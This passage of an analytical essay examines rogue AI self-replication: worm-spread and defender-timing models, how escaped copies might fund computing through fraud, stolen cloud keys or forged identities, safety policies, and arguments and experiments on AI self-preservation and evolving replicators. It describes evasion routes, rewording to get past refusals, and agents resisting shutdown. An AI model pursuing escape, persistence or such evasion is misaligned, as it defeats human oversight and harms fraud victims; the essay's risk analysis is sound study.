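Adapting to each target has the opposite effect, because it increases the number of machines a worm can use. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues) gives a formula for worms that try addresses at random, in which the copying rate equals the number of probes a copy sends per second multiplied by the share of all addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. Code Red had about 360,000 possible victims among 4.3 billion addresses. At ten probes a second, an infected machine would find a vulnerable machine roughly every 20 minutes.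 A worm that can exploit several kinds of flaw has more possible victims, so it finds one sooner and can infect more machines in total. Patching any one flaw protects only some of those machines.

Such a worm might spread even if most of its attempts to copy itself fail. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) breaks the copying rate down into the length of an attempt, its chance of success and the number of agents that each success adds. For agents that work independently, the population grows if the chance of success exceeds the share of agents lost during one attempt, divided by the number added per success. If an attempt takes an hour, a success adds one copy, and copies last ten days (240 hours), the break-even success rate is 1 in 240, or about 0.4%. Against easy targets, seven of the ten models that Air and colleagues tested did far better than that, while the other three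 never produced a working copy.

This calculation overestimates how well the worm would spread, because it assumes that a new target is always available and that failed attacks attract no attention. Still, it suggests that the odds of breaking into any one machine matter less than how long it takes to find suitable machines and how soon defenders react.

### How much time defenders have

*Internet Quarantine* estimates how quickly defences must react to a worm like Code Red under ideal conditions, with every network taking part. One of the two simulated defences blocks the address of each infected machine after a fixed delay. It works only if the delay is under 20 minutes, because an infected machine takes about that long to find another machine to infect. This limit is the same kind of break-even point as the 4.3 days in the worked example, but for a much faster replicator.

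The other defence blocks any message that contains the worm's code. Defenders can take up to two hours to start it, because after one detection they can recognise every copy. A faster worm shortens the deadline for both defences. If the worm sends 1,000 probes a second, even this one would have to start within about two minutes, which is too soon to wait for a person to decide.

Defenders can recognise every copy from one sample only if the copies look alike. *Internet Quarantine* notes that if a worm's code differed on every machine, defenders would have to block machines one by one. An AI worm that writes a new attack for each target comes close to such a worm. Air and colleagues found that their agents moved the weights in several ways and set up each copy differently. A watchful administrator could still notice the large transfers and GPU use, but ordinary AI work produces the same signs.

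Removing most of the copies may only delay the spread. If defenders shut down 99% of them in one sweep and then return to their earlier pace, the population recovers after about 6.6 doublings. That takes about five weeks at 5.3 days per doubling, or less than seven hours at one hour per doubling. The outbreak ends only if the sweep leaves so few copies that they die out by chance, or if defenders use the time to raise the removal rate or patch the remaining machines.

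Partial coverage can fail in a similar way. In another simulation, the 100 largest internet providers blocked a worm on 99.7% of the routes between networks. At 100 probes a second, the worm could still infect 18% of vulnerable machines within a day, even if the providers reacted in less than a second. It could spread through the few open routes because so many copies were probing.

### Where the model breaks down

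Both rates are constant in the birth-death model, which makes the odds of extinction look more certain than they are. A constant removal rate means that defenders catch some copies within hours and miss others for weeks. If every copy lasted exactly ten days, fewer would disappear before reproducing. The chance that one copy's line dies out would fall from 43% to about 14%, and the population would double every 3.5 days instead of every 5.3. The break-even life would still be 4.3 days, so it is a much safer guide than the odds of extinction.

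The copying rate is also likely to fall as a worm uses up the easiest targets. Guan and colleagues' worm spread at a roughly steady pace at first, rather than exponentially, then slowed as only the machines that were harder to infect remained. But a network of 33 machines has room for only about five doublings, so it can't show how a worm would grow on the internet. Chance affects how fast large outbreaks spread, too. In 100 simulated runs of a worm like Code Red, the average run had infected 55% of vulnerable machines after four hours, but the fastest 5% of runs had infected 80% or more.

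Copies may not act independently either. Crawley and Tanaka consider agents that pool their discoveries, so that a larger group has a better chance of breaking into new machines. Such a group shrinks if it is below a critical size and grows if it is above it, even if no single agent becomes more capable. Ecologists call this the strong Allee effect. In their illustration, Crawley and Tanaka assume that a group of 16 agents succeeds in 10% of its attempts but needs 20% to sustain itself. If each doubling of the group cuts its failure rate by about 2.4% of its current value, the critical size is 463 agents.

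If copies cooperate in this way, removing most of them could be enough, because a group below the threshold shrinks on its own. The danger is that a large group could escape together and take hold, whereas a lone copy would almost certainly fail. Safety tests on small groups would miss this. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has published results on cyber security tasks for groups of up to 16 agents, but has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem. Their model is deliberately simple, and two of its assumptions favour runaway growth: a joint success lets every member set up new agents, and usable machines never run short. Nobody knows whether real groups have such a threshold, or where it would lie.

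Copies can also share weaknesses. The formula for ten copies assumes that defenders catch each one separately. If one discovery exposes them all, ten copies are little harder to eliminate than one, and the chance of ending the outbreak is much higher than 1 in 4,000.

Finally, the removal rate tends to rise once defenders know about an outbreak, because they write filters and install patches. But copies can differ, for example when an agent edits its own code, and the variants that are hardest to find are then more likely to survive. Cadotte compares this to antibiotics, which can clear the susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to cause the next infection.

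The worked example shows how early success could mislead defenders. Suppose they cut the average life of 1,000 copies to two days, but one copy has a change that makes it and its descendants harder to find, so they last an average of ten days. On average, the total falls to about 18 copies by day 19, and the outbreak seems nearly over. But most of the remaining copies are descendants of the changed one, and the population passes 1,000 again around day 53.

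## What would escaped copies live on?

A running copy of an AI model occupies a processor and uses electricity around the clock, and somebody has to pay for both. A worm that only copies itself runs on machines it has broken into, so it stops spreading when it runs out of easy targets. Copies that also seek resources can rent machines with money they have earned or stolen. More of them can run at once, because they aren't limited to machines that are both badly protected and powerful enough. But a rented copy stops running if it can't pay its rent, even if no defender finds it.

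### From escape to harm

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024) describes how such a population might form. First, a model's weights leave their developer's control, whether because the developer publishes them, a thief steals them, or the model copies itself out. Some copies then end up running with nobody in charge. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of AI and cryptocurrency, points out that people might deliberately release an agent built to persist, or that an agent doing ordinary work might escape and replicate.

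The copies then need an income. Clymer and colleagues considered business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as an executive or a supplier to divert a payment. They estimated that agents with 5% of that market would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

The copies spend this money on processors to run more copies, which earn more money. If a data-centre GPU rents for $1 to $2 an hour, $100 million a year would keep 5,700 to 11,400 of them running continuously. Clymer and colleagues saw no decisive barrier to a rogue population that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

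A population of that size would attract the authorities' attention. Clymer and colleagues expected the copies to use existing anonymity tools and spread across many hidden clusters of processors, and they thought authorities would struggle to shut down a large share of these clusters. If the copies rented a hundred clusters under different names, each could require a separate investigation, some in countries that do not cooperate. During those investigations, copies on the remaining clusters could pay for replacements.

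The population would do serious harm only at the end of this process, and size alone would not be enough. Many copies of a mediocre fraudster would commit a lot of fraud, but to threaten a country they would also need a more dangerous skill, such as attacking power grids or making weapons.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, goes further than METR. It describes autonomous replication as an existential risk and argues that shutting down servers would become "ineffective" against a system that could replicate reliably. That claim is too strong, because shutting down a server still stops any copy running on it. The difficulty is finding the servers faster than the copies can pay for new ones.

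### Ways to get a processor

The simplest way to get a processor is to rent one, but cloud providers (companies that rent out computers) require a payment method, and banks check their customers' identities. Сизов (2026), in *Найбільшою перешкодою для розвитку ШІ є оплата обчислень*, a Ukrainian news article on how rogue agents might pay for computing, reports that these requirements were among the hardest obstacles in the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests. The agents' forged identity documents often looked like crude drawings from a basic paint program. Those tests used models from early 2025 or before, and newer models can presumably make better forgeries. An agent that already has access to its user's bank account may not need to forge anything.

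Escaped copies could use cryptocurrency to avoid needing a bank. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which examines how an agent might support itself, treats the ability to pay for computing directly in cryptocurrency as essential, because an agent has no legal identity with which to open an account. In one arrangement it describes, every copy has its own wallet and keeps what it earns. Freezing one wallet would stop at most one copy, but a copy that ran out of money would get no help from the others unless they chose to share.

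An agent could also steal computing power. In December 2026, according to Сизов, the AI company Perplexity reported that an autonomous AI hacker had spent two weeks trying to run advanced models at the company's expense through Amazon's Bedrock service. The attack failed. The security researcher Joshua Saxe describes a more ambitious version, in which agents work from inside victims' networks, where their requests to a model look like normal business traffic. They steal login details for cloud accounts and use them to start large numbers of GPU servers.

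Copies running on a stolen account could be discovered when the owner gets the bill, a risk they would avoid by renting their own. A hundred GPUs at $2 an hour each would add $4,800 a day. A small company would probably notice within a billing cycle, but a large one whose computing costs vary a lot might take longer.

An AI company has a great deal of computing power and the credentials for using it. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, told reporters that a model there could work out which employees were on holiday and use their access keys. The model would also already be in an environment set up to run it, avoiding the installation problems that stopped most of the agents in the Palisade tests. Sourbut classes this insider infiltration separately from full escape and regards both as hypothetical so far. The company could still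 switch off such copies once it found them, because it owns the machines.

A replicator could use household devices for free if it could break into them, but a cluster like Zhou and Freeman's 15 television boxes would produce only about 236,000 tokens a week. *Self-Sovereign Agent* mentions an AI agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. At 500 tokens per post, writing them would have taken the full output of more than four such clusters that week, not counting any reading or planning the model had to do.

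Single devices can run only much weaker models. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) put a one-billion-parameter model on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. The model followed the rules but tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One evening's trial of one small model is weak evidence, but a model that makes this kind of mistake would probably have trouble running a business.

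### What one copy would have to earn

Supporting itself would be demanding for even a single copy. Qwen3.6-27B, which was used in the Palisade tests, needs one GPU, which costs $168 a week at $1 an hour or $336 at $2 an hour.

The blogging agent's $200 a week comes to about $1.19 an hour. A copy with that income would have $32 left each week at the lower rent and would lose $136 at the higher one. This comparison is rough because the $200 comes from one report about one agent, which may have used a stronger model, and the budget leaves out storage and transaction fees.

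A copy can multiply only if it earns more than it spends. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes a copy that saves up to rent another machine and install itself there. Suppose that a new copy earns nothing in its first week, while it opens accounts and finds work, and that its parent pays that week's rent in advance. A parent that saves $32 a week would need more than five weeks to save the $168 rent.

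Few copies would last that long if defenders were removing them. With the constant removal rate used in the earlier examples and an average life of ten days, about half of all copies would survive their first week. Those would last another ten days on average, so the average across all copies is about five days of earning. The population shrinks unless a copy earns enough in those five days to cover its own rent and a successor's first week. If rent is $1 an hour, a copy has to earn about $58 a day, or $2.41 an hour.

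If copies last L days on average, the income needed to keep the population level is

rent × (1 + 7/(L × e^(−7/L))).

The table gives the result for several values of L.

| Average life of a copy | Income needed per hour, at a rent of $1 | Income needed per hour, at a rent of $2 |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 30 days | $1.29 | $2.59 |
| 10 days | $2.41 | $4.82 |
| 5 days | $6.68 | $13.35 |
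| 2 days | $117 | $234 |

The required income climbs steeply once copies last less than a week, because most then disappear before earning anything. At the lower rent, copies that earned as much as the blogging agent would have to survive for about 43 days on average. Defenders therefore don't have to find copies very quickly to bankrupt a population that lives on small honest earnings.

Scarcer chips would have a similar effect, since the income needed rises in proportion to the rent, and so would a larger model. Qwen3.5-122B takes up 119 gigabytes, too much for the memory of one 80-gigabyte GPU, so each copy would need at least two GPUs, and all the figures in the table would double. But a better model could also earn more.

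A single theft of $10,000 would pay the first week's rent for 59 copies at $1 an hour each, so the population would no longer depend on what each copy earned in its first few days. Whether rogue copies could support themselves therefore depends largely on how good they are at fraud and theft, and on how easily they can spend the proceeds.

### Competitors and ageing models

The budget takes the copy's income as given, but competition from other people running AI could reduce it. A company that sells blog posts or computer code can use a better model, open a bank account and sign contracts. If anyone can get the same work from an AI for $1 an hour, competition will tend to push the price towards $1, leaving a rogue copy little to save. A copy that turns to fraud would compete with criminals who also use AI and can pass identity checks. Rogue copies do have some advantages, since they can take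 work that a lawful business would refuse, they pay no wages, and the threat of prison may not deter them.

An escaped model would also fall behind. METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the doubling time of this horizon at about 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. At that rate, a model that escaped a year ago could manage tasks only about a tenth as long as the newest models can. Its competitors and the defenders' software would have improved over that year.

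A population might get around this by changing models. Zhou and Freeman note that an AI worm could download weights again from a public site instead of carrying them, and a copy could just as easily download a newer open-weight model. It would then no longer be replicating itself in the strict sense, but it might be about as dangerous to everyone else. The population would still lag behind companies with access to the best closed models.

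Earning money also makes copies easier to find, because each job involves a customer and a payment, and each fraud has a victim who may complain. A copy may therefore have to limit its earnings to avoid being found and removed. Resource-seeking can raise both the copying rate and the removal rate, and nobody knows which would rise more.

These doubts make it unlikely that rogue copies could win a large share of the world's processors, especially once governments and chip makers were trying to keep them out. They are weaker reasons to think the copies could not survive at all. Email spam and small-time fraud have persisted for decades despite determined efforts to stop them, and a few thousand copies could live on a tiny share of the income from either.

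METR gave rogue replication lower priority than other threats, even though Clymer and colleagues found no decisive barrier to it. Competition from better-equipped companies and criminals supports that choice. So does the likely order of events, because a model skilled enough to make a rogue population catastrophic could already do great damage without escaping, either when used by criminals or inside the company that built it.

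The threat also seems closer than it did in 2025. *The AI Risk Spectrum* compares GPT-5's time horizon that year, about 2 hours and 17 minutes, with an estimated requirement of weeks for autonomous replication. METR's November 2026 results give the best public models horizons of up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, in about six months. A longer horizon on software tasks wouldn't by itself show that a model can pass an identity check or launder money, but it does remove one of the main reasons to expect a self-supporting copy to fail.

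### Replication in company safety policies

AI companies publish policies that tie stronger safeguards to particular dangerous abilities. Replication was prominent in the early policies but now has much less effect on which safeguards they require.

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, for models that reached its replication threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but would not have to apply them. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that replication abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not call for ASL-3.

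Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The thresholds now cover two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research, but not replication. The threshold for high-stakes settings comes closest, but it concerns sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets, rather than an escaped copy living on fraud and rented servers.

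The thresholds also bind Anthropic less than they once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next level. The new version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Restoring replication to the list would therefore achieve less than it would have in 2023.

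Anthropic did not restore it after the 2026 experiments. In July, two months after the Palisade results, the company issued version 3.4, with changes to automated research and the handling of its risk reports. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December, seven weeks after the company's researchers warned that small models might soon replicate across household devices.

OpenAI took a similar course. Air and colleagues note that earlier versions of its Preparedness Framework, the company's equivalent policy, treated autonomous replication as a tracked ability that required safeguards. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cyber security, and AI self-improvement. Replication is now a research category. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes research categories as areas that could pose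 risks of severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking, and for which OpenAI is still developing threat models and tests.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and novel, and its harm would be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI set these criteria before the experiments of 2026. Those experiments strengthen the case that replication is plausible and measurable, since several teams have now produced it and counted how often it succeeds. They did not test severity, which depends on whether copies could support themselves and what they would do if they could.

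In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the approach itself, arguing that a company that defends only against threats it can "lay out in detail" will fail, and that autonomous replication is an especially clear example. The objection has some force here because the steps that remain untested, such as earning money under a false identity while defenders are searching, are hard to test safely. Waiting for a complete demonstration could therefore mean waiting for an actual escape. But a trigger set too low imposes burdensome safeguards on harmless models. Anthropic's original threshold would probably have done so, if the company was right about the abilities it described.

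Other organisations still test for replication. The UK AI Security Institute evaluates it as a possible precursor to AI systems escaping human control, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, assessed it as a separate risk in February 2026. These tests can give warning, but they do not require a company to delay a model.

OpenAI's cyber security category offers some indirect protection, because a replicator that breaks into its targets needs to be good at hacking. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) reported early evidence that the company's Astra model might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyber security, and OpenAI gave this as one reason for strengthening containment. But an agent that paid for its machines with money from email fraud would need far less hacking skill, and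 might become self-supporting well below the Critical level.

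## Where would a drive to persist or spread come from?

An AI system might spread because somebody told it to, or because it worked out that spreading would help with some other goal. A tendency to spread might also arise without anyone intending it, because when copies differ, the ones that spread the most come to outnumber the rest.

### Instructions

In the replication tests at Palisade, Toronto and Anthropic, agents needed no drive of their own to spread, because a person had written a prompt or a program telling them to. Someone could give the same instruction outside a laboratory without meaning any harm. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions a project called Automaton, whose creator likes the idea of releasing self-replicating agents into the world. The cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin tried unsuccessfully to explain why this was a bad idea.

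AI companies train their models to refuse some requests to build self-replicating AI, but whether a model refuses can depend on how the request reaches it. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, asked nine leading models to write a program that would let a small language model reproduce. Five wrote programs that worked and produced offspring that could also reproduce. The only refusal came when the provider's filter blocked the request to Claude Opus 5.5. Yet Opus 5.5, as Hintze's coding assistant, had written such programs for the rest of the study.

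An instruction that doesn't mention copying can also lead a system to copy itself. The hypothetical hospital system, for example, copied itself because it worked out that some patients would otherwise miss a dose.

### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the best-known argument that such reasoning will be common. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines drives as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Its main claim is that advanced AI systems of any design will have several such drives, including drives to protect themselves and acquire resources.

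Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot chooses the actions it expects to serve that goal best. It can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would improve its play, so it also has a reason to get more. The goal gives it no reason to avoid theft or violence. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, Omohundro concluded that without careful design the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

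The robot in this argument is a consistent maximiser, and Omohundro gave a reason to expect AI systems to become consistent maximisers too. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, wasting time and fuel, and anyone who notices can profit from it. A system able to redesign itself would remove such inconsistencies. According to a theorem in economics, it would then behave as if it were maximising a single measure of value, called a utility function.

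But the theorem doesn't restrict what the system values. A system that most values finishing its current task and then stopping is just as consistent as one that most values playing chess forever. Omohundro (2016) accepted in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that the argument fails for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but considered them irrelevant to most real systems.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in 2012 as the "instrumental convergence thesis". He held that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, but that a few intermediate goals would help with nearly all of them. These are preserving itself, keeping its goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring more resources. If Bostrom is right, people can predict some of what a very capable AI would do without knowing its final goal.

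### Counting the outcomes

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They modelled the world as a set of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent acts to collect as much reward as it can. They asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

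For example, an agent might be able to accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the four outcomes are given values at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so an agent that wants the best outcome has to stay on three times in four. If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of three, it would have to stay on 99 times in 100.

The theorem does not depend on random values. Any four different numbers, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest number in 6 of them, and another outcome gets it in the other 18. Whenever an assignment favours shutdown, swapping shutdown's number with another outcome's produces an assignment that favours staying on. Turner and colleagues showed that the same kind of swap works in many larger environments.

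They also defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measured it by the average value an agent can obtain from a given position across many reward functions. If each outcome's value in the example is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can pick the best of three outcomes gets 3/4. Staying on therefore gives the agent more power, even though the calculation assumes no fear of death or wish to dominate.

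In the video game Pac-Man, for example, ghosts can kill the player. When one direction leads straight to "game over" and the other leaves thousands of outcomes open, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. In the four-outcome example, an agent that looks only one step ahead would compare being off with being on at the next moment, and with random values it would prefer each half the time. The pressure to survive therefore comes from caring about a future in which the agent still has choices to make.

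### Does the argument apply to real systems?

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their theorem concerns optimal behaviour, which trained systems rarely achieve in complicated settings, and that developers do not choose reward functions at random. If training gives the highest value to shutting down when asked, the number of other outcomes does not matter. They responded that developers may find it hard to specify a reward that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

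In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) asked what follows if an AI's desires are random. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with desires about every detail of how the world might go, including how the agent gets what it wants. In a single choice between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. This includes a choice between shutting down and staying on, provided the agent has no decisions to make afterwards.

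The odds change when one action leads to further choices. Gallow found that the agent then tends to prefer the action that keeps more choices open, as in the four-outcome example. The agent is also somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, and in many decisions it is more likely to keep its desires than to change them. Gallow found no general tendency towards self-preservation or gathering resources.

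Keeping choices open usually requires survival, but Gallow describes a case in which it means risking death. An agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Many plans begin by playing and only one takes the safe option at once, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Real decisions about shutdown look more like the four-outcome example, because a system that is off makes no further choices. Still, an agent that values its options might take risks that an agent trying to survive would avoid.

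Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people with their goals, but few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, because hoarding would delay the milk. A tendency toward an outcome also doesn't make that outcome probable. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

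Other philosophers have questioned further steps. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to protect its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal is not failing at any goal it still has. This matters for shutdown because people may want to switch a system off to retrain it. One reply on the paper's LessWrong page is that people will probably build AIs that protect their preferences anyway, because humans roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that don't. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* objects that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and finds two leading accounts inadequate.

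A more practical objection is that, as Gallow notes, an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to have some arbitrary desire, and may not have desires at all. This only partly answers Omohundro, because the chess robot has exactly the goal its designers chose. It becomes dangerous because that goal has no end point and leaves out everything else the designers care about.

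The argument is therefore strongest for a system that plans far ahead in pursuit of an open-ended goal, and much weaker for one that lists the ten most-read BBC articles and stops. Longer assignments make systems more like the first, more dangerous kind, since an agent running a business for a year will meet many obstacles, and training may reward it for overcoming them. Experiments are needed to find out whether current models treat shutdown as another obstacle, because the theorem does not establish what training produces.

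### When copying helps

Survival and resources help with more goals than copying does. Omohundro's one-sentence argument for copying is that the chess robot should copy itself if it "can play more chess" that way. An agent with a different goal might gain nothing from a copy.

Copies can serve as backups. Omohundro (2013) argued in *Rational agents have universal drives* that systems would protect themselves by placing copies in different locations, so that losing one would matter less. This gives an agent a reason to make some copies, but not necessarily many. Suppose finishing a job is worth 100 points to an agent that has a 50% chance of surviving long enough to do it. Each backup independently has the same chance, and setting it up and hiding it loses the agent 10 points. The first backup adds 25 points of expected value and the second adds 12.5, but a third would add only 6.25, which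 is less than the 10 points lost by making it.

| Backups | Chance that at least one system finishes the job | Points gained from the latest backup, before its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 75% | 25 |
| 2 | 87.5% | 12.5 |
| 3 | 93.75% | 6.25 |

An agent with a goal that can be finished has reason to make a few backups at most. It should stop at two, for example, if the drawbacks of a third would outweigh the benefit. If its goal instead rewarded quantity, such as playing as many games of chess as possible, every copy could add as many games as the last, and the agent would have a reason to keep copying itself until it ran out of machines.

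A copy can also be a rival. If the robot wants to be world champion itself, a perfect copy would be its most dangerous opponent. Omohundro expected even copies that share a goal to keep protecting themselves, because each would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Copies given different instructions can also come into conflict, as when three instances of one Claude model used malware against one another in an Anthropic test. An agent that foresaw such conflicts might not copy itself, or might make copies that could do only a narrow job.

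### Selection without a plan

Natural selection requires no reasoning and operates wherever individuals vary, their offspring inherit the differences, and some of those differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI development can meet these conditions even when people do all the copying. Companies adapt AI agents to different tasks and give them different rules, then copy the designs that work and drop the others.

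In one of Hendrycks's examples, most companies tell their agents not to break the law, but a less responsible company tells its agents not to get caught. The agents with the looser rule have more options, so they tend to do better, and competitors feel pressure to copy them. Agents that persuade their overseers never to switch them off also stay in use longer. Hendrycks concluded that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. AI generations could be very short, so such changes might happen far faster than in biology.

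*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls a trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans, whatever the AI's motive. By that definition, an AI behaves selfishly if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. An AI that makes no effort to survive could therefore have selfish traits, and could become common because companies like what it does.

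This kind of selection acts on single systems as well as replicators, but the people doing the selecting have their own preferences. Dog breeders have favoured tameness for thousands of years, and a company that may need to stop an agent quickly has a reason to buy one that stops when told to. Hendrycks expected competition to weaken such preferences and proposed regulation and careful design to counteract this effect. His argument depends on how strong that competition turns out to be, which he did not measure.

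Escaped copies would face different selection pressures because they would have no customers to please. Inherited changes that made copies harder to find or quicker to spread would become more common, even if no copy had ever tried to survive.

### What Hintze's models did

For a long time, nobody tested whether language models could evolve this way by reproducing themselves. Hintze, who studies artificial life, compared five ways a model could reproduce and tested three. Others had already shown that a model can copy its weight file, and the last method in the table remains untested.

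| How the model reproduces | What its offspring inherits | Where variation comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It copies its weight file | The exact weights | Nowhere | It replicates but cannot evolve |
| It writes a program that trains a new model | The text of the program | Mistakes in writing the text | It evolves, and traits that selection ignores drift |
| It copies its weights with small random changes | The changed weights | The random changes | It dies out, stops changing, or improves slightly |
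| It trains a new model on its own output | The program and part of its knowledge | Mistakes in writing the text | The program survives almost intact, but much of the knowledge is lost |
| It copies its weights and gives the copy further training | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the texts | Not tested |

Evolution was clearest in tiny models that reproduced by writing a program. Each program trained a new model to write the same program, so a mistake in the text worked like a mutation. In one experiment with Hintze's software, each generation had 100 models with equal amounts of computing, and whatever a model did not use for its own training went towards offspring. The founding model was a deliberately poor copier, and only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. After 16 generations, that figure was 92%. The software did not reward accuracy, but accurate copiers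 left more working offspring.

Selection can also drive replicators to extinction, because it can favor a trait that leaves later generations unable to reproduce. In an earlier experiment, Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to reproduce. One mutant barely trained its offspring and used so little that it took 99 of the 100 places for parents. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

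Traits that did not affect selection decayed. One line of models carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France, that made no difference to which models reproduced. After 300 steps, copying errors had changed 26 of them, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. If a replicator's text included a rule against copying itself without permission, that rule could decay in the same way. Selection would not repair a copying error that damaged the rule, and would favour the damaged version if it spread faster.

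Hintze also tried mutating the weights directly, which avoids training a new model. Selection favoured models that were good at catching falling blocks in a simple game. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. Average scores rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because random changes broke the copying program faster than selection could remove the damage.

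Twelve populations survived at that rate by ceasing to mutate. In each, nearly every working model had come to write two extra characters that made the computer ignore the instruction to change the weights. A model with this error copied itself perfectly and never had broken offspring, so its descendants took over. A language model can stop its own evolution this way by lowering its mutation rate to zero, whereas organisms always make some copying errors. Hintze then ran 80 more populations in which exact copies could not reproduce, and all of them died out.

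For larger models, the obstacle was computing power. Hintze trained an offspring from scratch on the output of Qwen3-0.6B, a small general-purpose language model. The training took about two days on a data-centre GPU, and on a set of standard tests the offspring beat guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. Evolving a population of good copies this way would take far too much computing power at present.

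These experiments took place in a sandbox that supplied computing power and ran every program, so they do not show how a replicator would evolve on the internet. They do suggest that an escaped model that copies its own weights, as the Qwen agents did in the Palisade tests, would still have the same weights after a hundred generations. The population could change if people released several models, because the one that spread best would become more common, but copying alone would not produce a new model.

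### Agents that rewrite their own notes

The weights are only part of an agent. The agents in *Personality Self-Replicators*, which spread without copying their model, differ only in about 50 kilobytes of text. They can add to this text as they work, and their copies inherit the additions. Variation therefore takes very few resources and no model training.

Text also tolerates changes better than program code. In Hintze's smallest working replicator, every copying error that occurred was fatal because it broke the program. An agent's notes will usually still work if it adds a clumsy sentence to them. According to the post, agents could also combine files from several sources, so a useful trick could spread between lines with no common ancestor. In Anthropic's tests, the notes that helped later agents install models were useful inherited changes, although the researchers' own software passed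 them on.

Besides favouring skill, selection would probably also give agents a greater propensity to spread, according to *Personality Self-Replicators*. Suppose 10,000 copies are running, and defenders remove 10% of them a day. Most copy themselves only when a task requires it, and make 0.1 copies each a day. But ten have picked up a note to make a backup on a second server whenever one is available, and these make 0.2 copies each a day. On average, the copies with the note would be half the population after 69 days and 99% of it after 115. This could happen without any of them valuing its own survival, since the note might have begun as sensible advice about a server that kept crashing.

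The underlying model limits this process, because a note cannot give an agent abilities that its model lacks, and the model may refuse to follow an explicit instruction to spread. Selection would then favour notes that the model accepts. Such notes probably exist, since rewording a request often got around refusals in the Palisade tests. Most changes will still be useless or harmful, and many lines will die out before a helpful change appears.

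Further training could remove some of these limits because it changes the weights. A copy that trained on records of its own successful break-ins might become better at them and pass the improvement on. Hintze pointed to existing systems in which language models write their own training data, but knew of none that also passes on, varies and selects that data. Evolution by this route may be possible, but nobody has demonstrated it.

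### Would an indifferent replicator stay indifferent?

A replicator could start out indifferent to its own survival if a person told it to copy itself for some limited purpose, such as handling a heavy workload, and it had no wider tendency to persist. Whether its descendants stayed indifferent would depend mostly on what they inherited.

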